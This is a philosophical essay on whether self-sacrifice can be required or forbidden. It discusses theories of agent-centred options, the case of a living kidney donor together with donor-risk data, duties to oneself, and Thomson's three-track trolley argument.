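Michael Stocker, in 1976, and Michael Slote, in 1984, argued that common morality treats a person's own good differently from the good of others. Slote uses small cases. If I pass up a pleasure or don't bother to avoid a pain, and nobody else is concerned, I may be irrational or stupid, but surely not immoral. If I let somebody else suffer the same pain for no reason, I do wrong. Lazar's *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* has similar examples. In one, a person orders a Chinese takeaway when they would enjoy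 an Indian one more. In another, two people have walked for hours through a desert, and the larger one, who needs the last of the water more, gives it to the other. An act consequentialist has to call both choices wrong. The desert example is close to Akiva's case.

In the story of Gallant and the film, Gallant stays at home because he doesn't feel like going, so a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences can say that nothing is lost. To show that the difference isn't only in what people want, Sider changes the story so that Gallant really wants to see the film and stays at home anyway. This is odd but not wrong, whereas Goofus would still do wrong by denying him the ticket.

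### Sider's repair

A simple way to allow for self-sacrifice is to have people ignore their own good and do whatever is best for everyone else. Sider rejects this because it would oblige people to accept great pain to spare someone else an inconvenience. In his own theory, which makes that sacrifice optional, V is the total good and V₋ₛ the good of everyone except the agent. Act a outranks act b only if

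V(a) > V(b) and V₋ₛ(a) > V₋ₛ(b),

and an act is right if no alternative outranks it.

Under Sider's theory, the soldier may die for the older comrade, because taking cover is better in total and jumping is better for others. But he must die to save two, just as the passer-by must drown to save five, because the theory adds to utilitarianism an option to sacrifice oneself but no option to favour oneself. It also sets no minimum on the benefit to others, so it allows the soldier to die to save a comrade's foot, or even his boots.

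Sider's theory also has problems with ordinary sacrifices. *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent* (Meacham 2022) gives the example of a parent who can work overtime to buy a child a birthday present. Without overtime, each has 10 units of good. After one week of overtime, the parent has 8 and the child 11, and after two weeks, the parent has 7 and the child 12. Meacham takes Sider's theory to allow only acts that maximize either the total good or the good of others. One week does neither, so the parent may work two weeks or none, but not one.

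This is slightly unfair to Sider. As he words his theory, two weeks outrank one only if the total is also higher, and here both totals are 19. But a small change in the numbers brings the objection back. If the parent has 7.5 after two weeks, the total is 19.5, so two weeks beat one on both counts and giving the modest present is wrong again. Douglas Portmore, who defends a related theory, accepts results like this because he thinks it unreasonably selfish to make a sacrifice inefficiently. Meacham replies that if selling a leg to send the child to college were a more efficient sacrifice, a parent would be allowed to sell the leg or do nothing, but not to work overtime for a present.

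Other versions of the story count against Sider's own wording. Suppose the parent's partner also loses two units because of the overtime, and is happy to give them up. Overtime is then worse in total and worse for everyone other than the parent, so Sider has to call it wrong. Or suppose a manager has to approve the overtime. The manager gains and loses nothing, so only the total matters from the manager's position, and the manager must refuse. Similarly, a sergeant standing beside the soldier would have to hold him back from dying for the older comrade, although the soldier does nothing wrong by trying. Meacham points out that if everyone acted rightly by this standard, most sacrifices of this kind would be practically impossible.

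People who harm themselves presumably do so willingly, so the asymmetry might really be about consent. Slote considered this idea and rejected it, but Meacham thinks it is correct. On Meacham's theory, an act is right if it has the best outcome once we ignore losses, up to some amount, to people who consent to it. If we ignore up to two units of the parent's loss, one week of overtime scores 21, compared with 20 for none and 19 for two weeks. We can ignore the partner's loss in the same way, so the manager may sign.

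This explains the soldier's freedom to jump better than Sider's theory does, but it oddly implies that if he could save two comrades, he must still jump unless they both agree to his taking cover. If they agree, their losses no longer count either. Soldiers might well agree to this beforehand, but Urmson's soldier may take cover without anyone's agreement.

### Ranking acts twice

Portmore's own theory ranks acts twice, once by moral reasons and once by all the reasons a person has. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher in both. The soldier's own good does not count as a moral reason for him, but it counts heavily in the overall ranking. So with two comrades in danger, jumping is morally better and taking cover is better overall, and he may do either. He may also die for the older comrade, because that is also morally better than taking cover. The theory matches common opinion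 about both cases.

It does so by denying that a person's own good ever gives that person a moral reason. In *Accommodating Options*, Lazar imagines manna falling from heaven that would bring him 100 units of happiness or you 10. If his own happiness has no moral weight, it would be morally better to leave the manna to you, and he may take it only because he is permitted to be selfish. That seems wrong, since nobody has a prior claim to the manna and he would benefit far more. But if taking it is morally best, it comes first in both rankings, and he may no longer leave it to you. Self-defence raises the same difficulty. Killing a murderous attacker is justified because it is better that the innocent person survives, yet most people think she may let herself die instead.

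Portmore's theory also has an awkward result for heroes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepts that dying to save two people is irrational, though morally permissible. On the American philosopher Elizabeth Harman's view, by contrast, the soldier has most reason to jump, so taking cover is a mistake, but not morally wrong. Either way, the soldier who jumps or the one who takes cover is unreasonable, and nothing in Urmson's example suggests that.

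Lazar writes both options directly into his criterion. The soldier may take cover because the morally better act would require an unreasonable sacrifice from him. He may die for the older comrade because doing so is worse than the alternative only because of what he himself loses. The criterion gets these cases right, but Lazar doesn't claim that it explains why the acts are permissible.

Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert add limits to both options, and the limits depend on who benefits. In the encyclopedia's illustration, a person may prefer one unit of their own good to as many as ten of a stranger's, and one unit of a stranger's good to at most two of their own. The soldier could then give up his forty years to save a comrade with at least twenty left, but not to save a comrade's foot, if a foot is worth less than twenty years of life. For one's own child, the limit of ten might fall to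 two, and the limit of two might rise to three or four. Klein's men were presumably somewhere between strangers and children to him, so he would have less freedom to take cover, and more freedom to die for them, than if they were strangers.

If the soldier and his comrades count as strangers, and Scheffler's multiplier is ten, the theories give these verdicts on jumping:

| Jumping saves | Act consequentialism | Scheffler | Sider | Hurka and Shubert |
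|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comrade's foot | Wrong | Wrong | Optional | Wrong |
| One comrade with 30 years left | Wrong | Wrong | Optional | Optional |
| Two comrades with 40 years left | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Eleven comrades with 40 years left | Required | Required | Required | Required |

Hurka and Shubert come closest to common opinion, but that is partly because one can choose the numbers to fit it.

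### Kagan's challenge

Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) is the most thorough attack on options. He starts from the claim that everyone accepts some reason to promote the good. He argues that anyone who thinks we may sometimes disregard that reason must explain why, and that the existing explanations either fail or just restate that we have options.

Lazar turns Kagan's objections into tests for any defence of options. It must not produce too few options or too many, it must produce permissions rather than duties, and it must fit a wider moral theory and add something to the bare belief in options. He also thinks a good defence should cover self-sacrifice. Scheffler argued that people naturally care more about their own lives and projects than an impartial observer would, and that morality should reflect this. That fits the soldier who takes cover, but it could equally support a duty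 to take cover, and it doesn't explain why a soldier may jump on the grenade. It also works less well for small costs, since giving up one evening a fortnight to volunteer hardly ruins anyone's projects.

Lazar's own defence starts from moral status, the kind of importance that people have and things lack.

1. If a person had to accept a loss whenever someone else would gain slightly more, only the size of the loss and the gain would matter. The person would be a "mere site" where value occurs.
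2. People are not mere sites. They matter in themselves, whatever their interests in a particular choice.
3. So they need not always accept such losses.
4. Nor must they always choose what is best for themselves, because then, too, only their interests would matter.

The same idea limits the options. Other people also matter in themselves, so one may not harm them for a slightly larger gain. Their well-being matters too, so one must make reasonable sacrifices to help them. Lazar thinks this duty can extend to giving up one's life. He argues that if it would be permissible to kill someone for the sake of some number of people, there must also be a number for whom one has to die.

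The argument works better for the soldier who jumps than for the one who takes cover. Its opening step concerns very small differences, such as losing 10 so that someone else gains 11, but two lives are twice as much as one. A rule that people must die whenever this would save at least two others does not require anyone to make Lazar's marginal trades, but it still requires what Urmson thought nobody could demand. Lazar accepts that his argument does not settle which options people have.

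In a companion paper, he appeals to self-ownership. Because your interests belong to you, he argues, you have a say in whether they count for or against an act. The soldier who dies for the older comrade is therefore entitled to disregard his own loss. Fiona Woollard, a British philosopher, makes a related argument for being allowed to refuse. If we had to give up our bodies and time whenever someone else would benefit slightly more, she argues, they would be no more ours than anyone else's. Kagan could ask whether owning something in this sense is any different from having the option to keep it or give it up. Rabbis such as Waldenberg, who think of life as a loan from God, will not accept that it belongs to us.

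In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* (2025), Pummer argues that the permission to refuse a sacrifice cannot rest entirely on what you would lose. In one of his cases, you can save a stranger from a collapsing building only by letting the rubble destroy your arms, but you will immediately receive robotic ones that are stronger and more dexterous. You would be better off overall, so there is no net loss to give extra weight to, yet it seems that you may refuse. Uncertainty, psychological difficulty or damage to your projects might explain this, so Pummer changes the cases to remove each of them. He thinks you may still refuse, because you have some authority over how your life unfolds when your alternatives are valuable in different ways. A passing preference is not enough, since you must press a button that would save a stranger even if you don't feel like it.

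This bears more on Oates than on the soldier, who loses everything by jumping. Suppose Oates had a week to live and leaving gave his friends an expected gain of 0.15 of a life, or four and a half years if each had thirty ahead of him. Even at ten times its normal weight, his week counts for only ten weeks. If his permission to stay depended only on how much he would lose by leaving, he would have had a duty to leave the tent, which few people would say of a dying man. Pummer's idea offers a way to deny that he had this duty, if how someone spends their last week is the kind of choice Pummer has in mind, though his examples are about careers, a new company and the robotic arms.

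One could avoid Kagan's challenge by denying that we have any general reason to help strangers, since not helping would then need no justification. Pummer rejects the extreme form of this view, because you still have a reason to press the button even if pressing it would cause you months of pain. He therefore accepts much of Kagan's starting point and needs a permission that can justify not helping despite that reason.

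Kagan is right that nobody has derived options from something a consequentialist must accept. But consequentialists face the same demand for a deeper justification. They believe that everyone's good gives everyone a reason to act, and their explanation of this also has to stop somewhere. Lazar says that principles this basic can be defended only by how much they explain. By that standard, the permission to sacrifice oneself is easier to defend than the permission to refuse, because a soldier who sacrifices himself agrees to his own death, whereas if he refuses, his comrades die without having agreed to it.

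### If the hero owed it to himself to live

Suppose instead that everyone owes it to themselves not to give up their life. Then Urmson's soldier breaks a duty, just as Donne's martyrs would, and it seems we ought to have stopped him or at least regretted what he did. The study sheet on Sefaria shows how uncomfortable this is, calling Klein "a hero of heroes" and then asking whether Jewish law regards such an act as pious, frowned upon or even prohibited. Halperin's exception for war might cover Klein, but Urmson's soldiers were only training.

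A defender of the ban could say that the soldier acts wrongly but that we admire his courage, as people sometimes admire courage in a bad cause. But people admire more than Klein's courage. According to the newspaper Israel Hayom, Israelis have told his story in elementary schools, high schools and courses that prepare teenagers for the army, which would be strange if they thought his act was wrong. This is not conclusive, because a country at war has other reasons to praise soldiers who die for their comrades.

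It seems more promising to say that the duty to live gives way when enough lives are at stake, but then it is hard to keep the sacrifice optional. If the soldier has a duty to live and a duty to save his comrades, he must follow the weightier one, so jumping is either required or forbidden unless the two are equal or there is no fact about which is weightier. A threshold would therefore turn the hero from a wrongdoer into someone who did what he had to, and Urmson's point was that he is neither.

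The ban could also apply only to people who intend their own death, though it is disputed whether the soldier does. Or, if the soldier owes the duty to himself, he might be able to release himself from it. Kagan argues that anyone who knowingly harms himself has already consented. If so, the duty would never forbid a willing sacrifice.

Lazar still accepts a much weaker duty. If people matter in themselves, they should treat themselves accordingly, which he thinks may rule out abasing oneself, for example by voluntarily entering slavery. A soldier might break this duty if he dies to save a comrade's boots because he believes his life is worth no more than that, but he does not break it if he values his life as highly as his friends' lives and gives it up to save them.

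## Donating a kidney: whether we owe duties to ourselves

Urmson's soldier would die if he jumped on the grenade, so it is easy to excuse him if he takes cover. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger usually loses a few weeks to recovery and some kidney function, while the stranger may gain years of life. Most people still think nobody has to donate, but the donor's loss seems too small to explain why.

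### What the donor risks and what the patient gains

About 39 per cent of kidney transplants worldwide use a living donor, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Living-Related Kidney Donors Over 26 Years*. The standard estimate used to be that 3.1 donors in 10,000 die within 90 days, based on donations between 1994 and 2009. *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie 2024) reports 36 such deaths, one of them a homicide, among 164,593 American donors. The rate was 3.0 per 10,000 from 1993 to 2002 and 2.9 in the next decade, close to the older estimate. It fell to 0.9 from 2013 to 2022, when 5 of 58,656 donors died. With so few deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.0, but the best estimate is now just below the one in 10,000 that some rabbis treat as negligible. Over the whole period, men died at four times the rate of women.

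Donors usually leave hospital after two or three days and return to normal life within three to six weeks, according to *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors*. At first they lose about 30 per cent of their kidney function, rather than half, because the remaining kidney works harder (*Non-Maleficence toward Young Kidney Donors* gives a range of 25 to 40 per cent). *Long Term Outcomes in Living Kidney Donors Over 30 Years* followed 1,863 Swiss donors for a median of 12 years and found that their kidney function remained stable on average after the initial loss.

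*Changes in Kidney Function Following Living Donor Nephrectomy* summarises two large studies that seem to disagree about the risk of kidney failure. In a Norwegian study, 1,901 donors developed kidney failure about eleven times as often as similar people who had not donated, and were 40 per cent more likely to die of cardiovascular disease. In the other study, only 11 of 3,698 donors developed kidney failure, about the same rate as in the general population. Both can be right, because doctors accept only healthy donors, who would have had less kidney disease than average if they had kept both kidneys. Even with the increase, the risk generally stays below 1 per cent after 15 years. Most of the Norwegian donors had given to close relatives, and most of their kidney failures came from immunological diseases, which can run in families. Someone who donates to a stranger may therefore run less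 risk.

The patient gains much more than this. *The ERA Registry Annual Report 2022* estimates that in Europe a man in his early twenties can expect to live another 21 years on dialysis and 41 with a working transplant, while a man in his late sixties can expect 5 and 9. Doctors tend to choose fitter patients for transplants, which explains part of the gap. But *Survival benefit of living donor kidney transplantation in patients on hemodialysis*, a Japanese study that compared 675 recipients with similar patients on dialysis, found that a transplant halved the risk of death. The patient might otherwise have received a kidney from someone who had died, but that kidney can then go to the next person on the waiting list, so a living donor still adds one to the supply.

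### The sum for a healthy stranger

Suppose a healthy woman of forty, who would otherwise live another 45 years, is thinking of donating a kidney to a stranger. At 0.9 deaths per 10,000 donors, the operation shortens her life expectancy by a day and a half. If donating raises her chance of kidney failure by one percentage point, and kidney failure would shorten her life by 20 years, that adds about ten weeks. If we count six weeks of recovery as entirely lost, the total is about four months.

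If the transplant accounts for only half of the European gap, her kidney gives the younger man ten years and the older man two. An act consequentialist must therefore tell her to donate, whichever man would get it. The heart disease in the Norwegian study would increase her expected loss, but it would have to shorten the average donor's life by more than a year and a half to change this conclusion even for the older man.

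An option to favour herself protects her less than it protected the soldier. With Scheffler's multiplier of ten, her four months count as three years and four months, so she may refuse the older man but not the younger one. Yet people who think she may keep her kidney don't usually ask how old the patient is.

### Whose kidney it is

Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, looks for her excuse in the fact that the kidney is hers. She has a right to it, so nobody thinks a surgeon may take it without asking, even for a stranger who needs it more. Muñoz asks why this right should stop mattering when the owner herself decides. On Ross's view, which has no options, others may not seize her kidney for the greater good, but she must still donate it.

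A right must be held against someone. Muñoz argues that if a right limits what the woman herself has to do, it must be a right against herself, and a right against oneself corresponds to a duty to oneself. Kant also believed in duties to oneself, but he thought they could forbid donation, even of a tooth. So a duty to oneself might make the woman's gift wrong or make her refusal permissible.

### The paradox of self-release

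Marcus Singer, an American philosopher, argued in 1959 that the idea of a duty to oneself contradicts itself. (He is not the Peter Singer of the drowning child.) He had three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

Suppose the woman owes it to herself to keep both kidneys. Then she has a right against herself that she keep them, by the first premise. By the second, she can release herself from the duty by giving up that right, but by the third she can't. So she has no such duty, and the same argument applies to any other duty to oneself.

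Each premise seems plausible when two people are involved. If a friend owes me five dollars, the friend has to pay unless I waive the debt. If I owe myself five dollars, I can waive the debt whenever I would rather not pay, so it is hard to see what I was ever bound to do. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes similarly argued that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him is not subject to the law, because "he is free, that can be free when he will".

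Singer accepted the conclusion. He thought that when people say they owe themselves a holiday, they mean that they have every right to take one and would be foolish not to. Anita Allen, an American philosopher and lawyer, asks why we should suppose that they don't mean what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the issue goes beyond how people talk, since many people think it is morally wrong to debase oneself for a few dollars even if nobody else suffers. Singer could answer that doing so is degrading or stupid but wrongs no one.

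If Singer is right, the woman has no duty to herself that forbids donating. But she also can't use Muñoz's defence of her refusal, and has to justify it by the sacrifice donating would require of her.

### Duties that nobody can waive

Kant stated the paradox more than 150 years before Singer. If the self that imposes a duty is, in the same sense, the self bound by it, that self could always release itself. Kant meant to prevent this by distinguishing the person as a natural creature from the person as a free moral agent. On his view, the agent imposes the duty on the creature that has the kidneys and the wishes, and the creature cannot end the duty by wishing to be free of it.

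Modern Kantians usually make the point by separating two kinds of duty. Other people can enforce my debts and contracts or release me from them. But my neighbours can't release me from the duty to care about them for their own sake, because they can't stop mattering just by saying so. I can't stop mattering that way either, so I can't release myself from the duty to respect myself.

In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, Muñoz thinks this gives Singer most of what he wanted. A requirement that nobody may enforce or cancel looks to him more like moral advice than a duty. And if one part of a person owes something to another part, neither the one who owes it nor the one who is owed it is a person. These are fair objections to the word "duty", but they don't settle whether the woman may donate, since an act can be wrong without violating a duty to anyone. The harder question for Kantians is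 what self-respect requires. Kant's remark about the tooth suggests that she must keep her kidney. But she can think as highly of herself as of the stranger and still decide that one kidney is enough for her, and it is not obvious how that disrespects herself.

The philosopher Alison Hills starts from rights that people can't give up. A man's consent, for example, doesn't make it permissible to beat him to death. If his right to life survives his consent, the matching duty binds everyone, including him. This escapes the paradox by denying the second premise, but only for a few very important rights. Kanygina (2018), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, a thesis with the same title as Muñoz's, objects that duties to oneself then become rare exceptions in a morality that is otherwise about other people. A duty to keep one's kidneys would probably not be one of the exceptions, because Hills defends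 a duty not to do oneself grave and pointless harm, and a donation that gives someone ten more years of life is not pointless.

Paul Schofield, an American philosopher, argues that a person can owe himself a duty from which he can't yet release himself. A young smoker harms the person he will be at sixty, who can fairly demand that he stop. Only someone with that later point of view could release him from the duty, and he doesn't have it yet. If a woman is considering donating a kidney at forty, the question is what she could demand of her younger self at seventy. If her remaining kidney fails, she may wish she had kept the other, or she may be glad that someone else lived.

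Muñoz objects that Schofield's view would make it wrong for me to have my wisdom teeth out. The operation imposes pain on my later self for the sake of a still later self who will be better off. If I must treat these selves like other people who have not agreed, I may not do this, just as I may not hurt one stranger to spare another greater pain. Schofield replies that he has not said how strict duties to oneself are. But then, as Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself*, he needs to explain why they are so much weaker than duties to others. Without that explanation, his theory doesn't tell the woman whether she may donate.

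### Duties from which we can release ourselves

The remaining way out is to deny the third premise. G. A. Cohen, a Canadian political philosopher, thought Hobbes had made a simple mistake about the sovereign. A king who has passed a law against littering, and has not exempted himself, breaks the law if he drops litter before repealing it. His power to repeal it shows only that he has no right to complain. Muñoz says the same about moral duties, and gives the example of a student who must attend a class until he signs the form to drop it.

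Schofield answers that someone with a duty like this resembles a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that such a prisoner is still restrained until she uses the keys, which may be difficult. Schaab also argues that people see themselves in several ways, for example as a philosopher and as someone who likes video games. In Schaab's view, a wish to play games cannot release the philosopher from a duty to finish a paper; only a reason that counts from the philosopher's own point of view could do that.

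Kanygina's account of what release requires, as Schaab reports it, is easier to apply to donors. A medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, while a leading scientist takes the same drug after careful thought because she judges the likely discovery worth the risk. The scientist has released herself from her duty not to harm herself, but the student hasn't. A woman who has thought for months about donating is like the scientist. Someone who volunteers at a party and goes through with it out of embarrassment is more like the student.

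In the thesis, Kanygina sets a stricter condition, under which people can release themselves from a duty to themselves only when this is necessary to maintain "a meaningfully autonomous life". Few donors would meet this condition. The woman would have lived just as independently if she had never heard of the stranger, so the condition seems to forbid her donation unless giving is central to the life she has chosen. The looser condition, that she must really stand behind her decision, fits better with what people admire in donors.

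### Choosing as a form of consent

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, go further and reject the self-other asymmetry altogether. They claim that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against anyone else. This is compatible with the fact that I wrong a stranger if I pinch his arm but wrong nobody if I pinch my own, because the stranger has not agreed. If a friend lets me pinch her arm, the pinch is just as senseless and wrongs nobody either. To prove an asymmetry, one would need two cases that differ only in whether the person harmed is oneself, and they think nobody has found such a pair.

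One difficulty is that people don't ask themselves for permission. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt answer that rights can lapse without anyone saying "yes". On their view, when everyone concerned makes an informed, competent and free decision together, nobody's rights forbid carrying it out. If my hands are injured and we decide together that you will pour coffee into my mouth, you don't wrong me by doing so. When I drink my own coffee, I am both the person acting and the person affected, so my decision is enough. In the same way, a woman who decides to donate a kidney has waived her right against losing it. Meacham similarly used consent to explain the parent's overtime, but he did not speak of rights against oneself.

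Ignorance is a harder case for defenders of the symmetry view. Doctors wrong a patient if they operate without telling her the risks, and the symmetry view seems to imply that people also wrong themselves when they act without knowing the risks. Stocker, an early defender of the asymmetry, thought this implication plainly false.

To answer him, they imagine that you have developed an allergy to lavender that nobody knows about, and that I put lavender oil in the diffuser. My act is wrong given the facts but not given my evidence, so I have a complete excuse. The same is true of you if you put the oil in yourself. But if you had warned me several times and I wasn't listening, I would be to blame. Likewise, they say, if you carelessly forget your own allergy, you have wronged yourself and have the same grounds for blaming yourself as you would for blaming me.

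Among kidney donors, the careless person might be a man who knows he has high blood pressure and never asks how it affects his risk. In Massie's figures for 2004 to 2022, donors with a history of high blood pressure died at a rate of 7.5 per 10,000, compared with 1.4 for the others, though this rests on only three deaths. On the symmetry view, he has not properly waived his right and so violates it. Many people would say he was only foolish, but if he falls ill he may well blame himself for not asking, and blame is how we respond to wrongs.

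### Kagan's self-constraint argument

If people have waivable rights against themselves, there is a quick argument that donating is optional. Kagan, who rejects options, invented it on his opponents' behalf. For the kidney it goes like this:

1. It is wrong to take a kidney from someone who has not agreed, even to save a stranger.
2. By symmetry, this protects the woman from herself as well as from surgeons.
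3. If she wants to donate, she agrees, and her act is like operating on a willing donor. So she may donate.
4. If she does not want to donate, she has not agreed, and giving the kidney would be like taking it from an unwilling donor. That is wrong, so she cannot be required to do it.

Kagan then rejects the argument. He asks whether she could ever give up her kidney without her own agreement. If she could, she might force an operation on herself against her will and so wrong herself, which he finds bizarre. If she couldn't, nothing she does can violate her right, so the argument's last step, which depends on a wrong act, fails. He also points out that even if she may keep the kidney as long as she withholds her agreement, nobody has shown that she may withhold it when agreeing would be best. Perhaps she has to agree, as an act consequentialist would have said at the start.

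Muñoz accepts the first objection in part. He agrees that the woman can't deliberately violate her own right, since choosing to donate waives it. He also recognizes that the argument falsely implies that donating would be wrong for a woman who has not agreed to it. Donating is not wrong for anybody in her position, and even someone who decides to keep her kidney would have done something admirable by giving it.

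Muñoz responds by giving the right a different role. Suppose there is a prize behind a door, and also a bomb that switches itself off whenever you come near. The bomb can't hurt you, so it gives you no reason to stay out. Similarly, the woman's right gives her no reason against donating, because it disappears if she donates. But if she refuses, she can still use it to defend herself. When someone asks how she could let a stranger die, she can answer that it is her kidney and she is not willing to give it up. Muñoz thinks this justifies her refusal, even though the balance of reasons favoured donating.

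The right can be outweighed, and Muñoz says he would have to give up a kidney if it could save 10,000 lives. But the size of the donor's loss doesn't settle whether she must donate. So she may refuse both the younger man and the older one, which Scheffler's multiplier did not allow.

Schaab objects that the woman's defence of her refusal to donate is circular, since it rests on a right that remains in force only because she is unwilling to donate. This isn't quite fair, because she had the right before she decided, and her refusal only leaves it in place. But she still has to show that she may leave it in place, which was Kagan's last objection. Muñoz replies that her rights belong to her just as her body does. If others may not take them away for the greater good, then by symmetry she need not give them up for it either. He admits that she sometimes must give them up, for example if she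 has promised a friend blood for an operation.

Consequentialists will deny that her rights belong to her in this sense, and Muñoz has no argument that would force them to agree. He says he assumes that we have both rights and options and wants to understand how they are connected. Given that assumption, his account has an advantage over the multiplier, because it explains with a single idea why the surgeon may not take the kidney and why the woman need not offer it.

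### A second kidney, then a heart

Suppose the donor has already given one kidney and now offers the other. He would need dialysis, so the registry figures apply to him as well. If he is in his early twenties, his life expectancy would fall from about 60 more years to 21, while a recipient of the same age would gain at most 20. An act consequentialist has to forbid the gift, because the net loss is at least 19 years. If the donor is in his late sixties, he loses about 13 years. Giving the kidney to the younger man is then right, and even required, if the transplant adds 20 years, but wrong if it adds only ten.

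A donor who gives his heart dies, but the surgeon could also use his lungs, liver and kidneys, so one volunteer might save five people. This is the surgeon's case described at the beginning, except that the healthy patient asks for the operation. Act consequentialists think he must ask for it, provided nothing else goes wrong. For Singer, the volunteer owes himself nothing, so any objection must come from his duties to others or from what the surgeon does.

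Kant would certainly have forbidden the volunteer to offer his heart, since he condemned Curtius. Kanygina's strict condition seems to forbid it too, because a gift that ends a person's life can't be necessary to maintain an autonomous life. It is less clear whether Hills's view forbids it. A right to life that nobody can give up would rule out the operation, but a duty to avoid pointless harm would not, because the operation saves five people.

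Schofield's theory gives the strangest result, because the duty to one's future self disappears when the sacrifice is greatest. A kidney donor has a future self who may complain about the loss, but a heart donor has none. The encyclopedia raises the same problem about suicide. It is hard to owe anything to the future self the heart donor would otherwise have had, because nobody will ever occupy that point of view.

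Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think that a person could in principle waive his right to keep his heart, but not for just any purpose. In their view, a volunteer who gives his healthy heart to a stranger with a mild irregular heartbeat violates his own right, even if he is calm, well informed and under no pressure. They leave open where the limit lies, but a young man who offers his second kidney, losing 39 years of life to give someone else 20, may be close to it.

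### What the surgeon may do

The philosopher Carl Elliott thought it admirable for a patient to offer his heart to someone who needs it, but wrong for a doctor to remove it. He would not object if a man could somehow transplant his own heart. These judgments appear to refute symmetry, since the patient's consent seems to be enough to justify his own act but not the surgeon's.

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt reply that the donor knows whether he means it, while the surgeon has to work this out from conversations, and an offer to die is itself a reason to wonder whether the patient is well. They think the operation might be permissible if the surgeon could know the donor's mind as easily as the donor does. They also ask how a person could have more authority over his own body than he can lend to someone acting for him. I think they are right that uncertainty explains much of our discomfort. It may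 not explain all of it, since some doctors would refuse even if they were certain, because they believe killing patients is not their job.

The Catechism of the Catholic Church has a rule that covers both the donor and the surgeon. It allows transplants if the risks to the donor are proportionate to the good sought for the recipient, which permits giving one kidney. But it forbids directly causing the "disabling mutilation or death" of a human being, even to delay other people's deaths. That rules out taking a living donor's heart and probably a second kidney. The word "directly" raises the problem of closeness again. The recipient needs the donor's heart, not his death, and would do just as well if a mechanical pump kept the donor alive. Most defenders of the rule would answer that cutting out a man's heart with nothing to replace it is too close to killing him for the difference to matter.

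Transplant medicine has a narrower principle, the dead donor rule, under which doctors may take vital organs only from people who have already died. The rule doesn't settle whether it is wrong for a living person to volunteer. Rule consequentialists can defend it even if they would approve of an ideal volunteer, because a hospital that accepted living heart donors would attract people who were in despair or pressed by their families, and other patients might be afraid to go there. Some bioethicists would make an exception for dying patients who have already decided to stop life support and want to donate, since waiting for death can damage the organs. These patients would give up even less time than Oates did.

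The soldier and the passer-by could act alone, but a heart donor needs a surgeon, so a rule that binds only surgeons is enough to prevent the sacrifice. Someone who rejects duties to oneself, or thinks that we can waive them, can therefore accept the dead donor rule without believing that the volunteer would do wrong. A kidney donor also needs a surgeon, who may also misjudge whether she really wants to donate, but she will almost certainly survive and be able to say that the surgeon was mistaken.

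## A trolley with three tracks: imposing a cost one would not bear

The heart donor agrees to die, and the surgeon acts for him. In a case that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 2008, a bystander can save five strangers either by killing a worker who has not agreed to die or by dying himself. Thomson used the case to ask whether people who would not give up their own lives for strangers may sacrifice someone else's.

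Her case belongs to a dispute that began in 1967, when the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram. Five men are working on the track ahead, and one man is on the only other track he can steer onto. Foot thought that the driver should steer towards the one, but that nobody may kill a man to make a serum from his body to save several patients. She explained this by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill someone wherever he steers, so he should kill as few as possible, whereas the serum-maker must choose between killing one person and letting several die.

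Thomson replied with the case of a bystander who can turn a runaway trolley by throwing a switch beside the track. He lets five people die if he does nothing and kills one if he throws the switch, so Foot's reasoning forbids him to throw it. Thomson thought he may throw it. According to Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, about 90 per cent of people who took an online test run by the psychologist Marc Hauser agreed, but only about 10 per cent thought he may push a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The trolley problem is to explain why he may throw the switch but may not push the man.

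Thomson worked on the trolley problem for three decades and then decided that it did not exist. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) describes how Thomson's graduate student Alex Friedman went through the proposed solutions, including hers, and found that none worked. He concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch. Thomson came to agree with him and with Foot, and her own argument for this new view was the three-track case.

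### The argument

The switch in the new case works in both directions. If the bystander throws it to the right, the trolley kills one worker. If he throws it to the left, it kills the bystander himself, who is standing on that track. He can also leave it alone. Thomson's argument runs as follows:

1. The bystander need not kill himself to save the five, though doing so would be a good deed.
2. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and can pay what it costs, may do it only if he pays the cost himself, other things equal.
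3. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the worker when he could turn it onto himself. He may die or let the five die.
4. Now remove the left-hand track. If the bystander would not have turned the trolley onto himself, he cannot decently think himself entitled to make the worker pay a price that he would have refused to pay.
5. If he would have turned it onto himself, he still may not decide for the worker, who need not give up his life and has not agreed to.
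6. So he may not turn the trolley onto the worker even when there is no third track.

Thomson compares the bystander to someone who wants to give money to Oxfam, doesn't feel like using his own, and steals it from somebody else. She thinks the bystander behaves much worse than the thief because the bystander takes a life. *The Trolley Non-Problem?* (2012), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post that defends her conclusion, quotes the comparison.

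She does not admire the bystander who turns the trolley onto himself, either. The same post quotes her remark that a readiness to die "simply on learning" that five others would live shows "a serious moral defect". The passer-by who closes the gate in the tunnel fits this description, since all he knows about the five is that they will live if he dies. Her argument doesn't depend on this remark, because it requires only that the bystander may refuse.

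### Small costs and large ones

The rule that people must make the sacrifices their own good deeds require seems right for the stolen donation, but it fails when the sacrifice is small. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) imagines five people who need a life preserver. A woman and a man on the shore each have a spare one, but neither will throw their own. If the woman throws the man's, she may be acting indecently, but she does not act impermissibly, since either of them ought to have thrown one anyway.

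Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, gives a similar example. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five people can't decently think himself entitled to blacken another person's toenail to save them. He must still do it, because the lives matter so much more. Shaver also imagines a president who dodged the draft when he was young. He may be in no position to bring it back, but whether he should depends on whether the country needs soldiers. In both examples we think badly of the person and still think the act is right.

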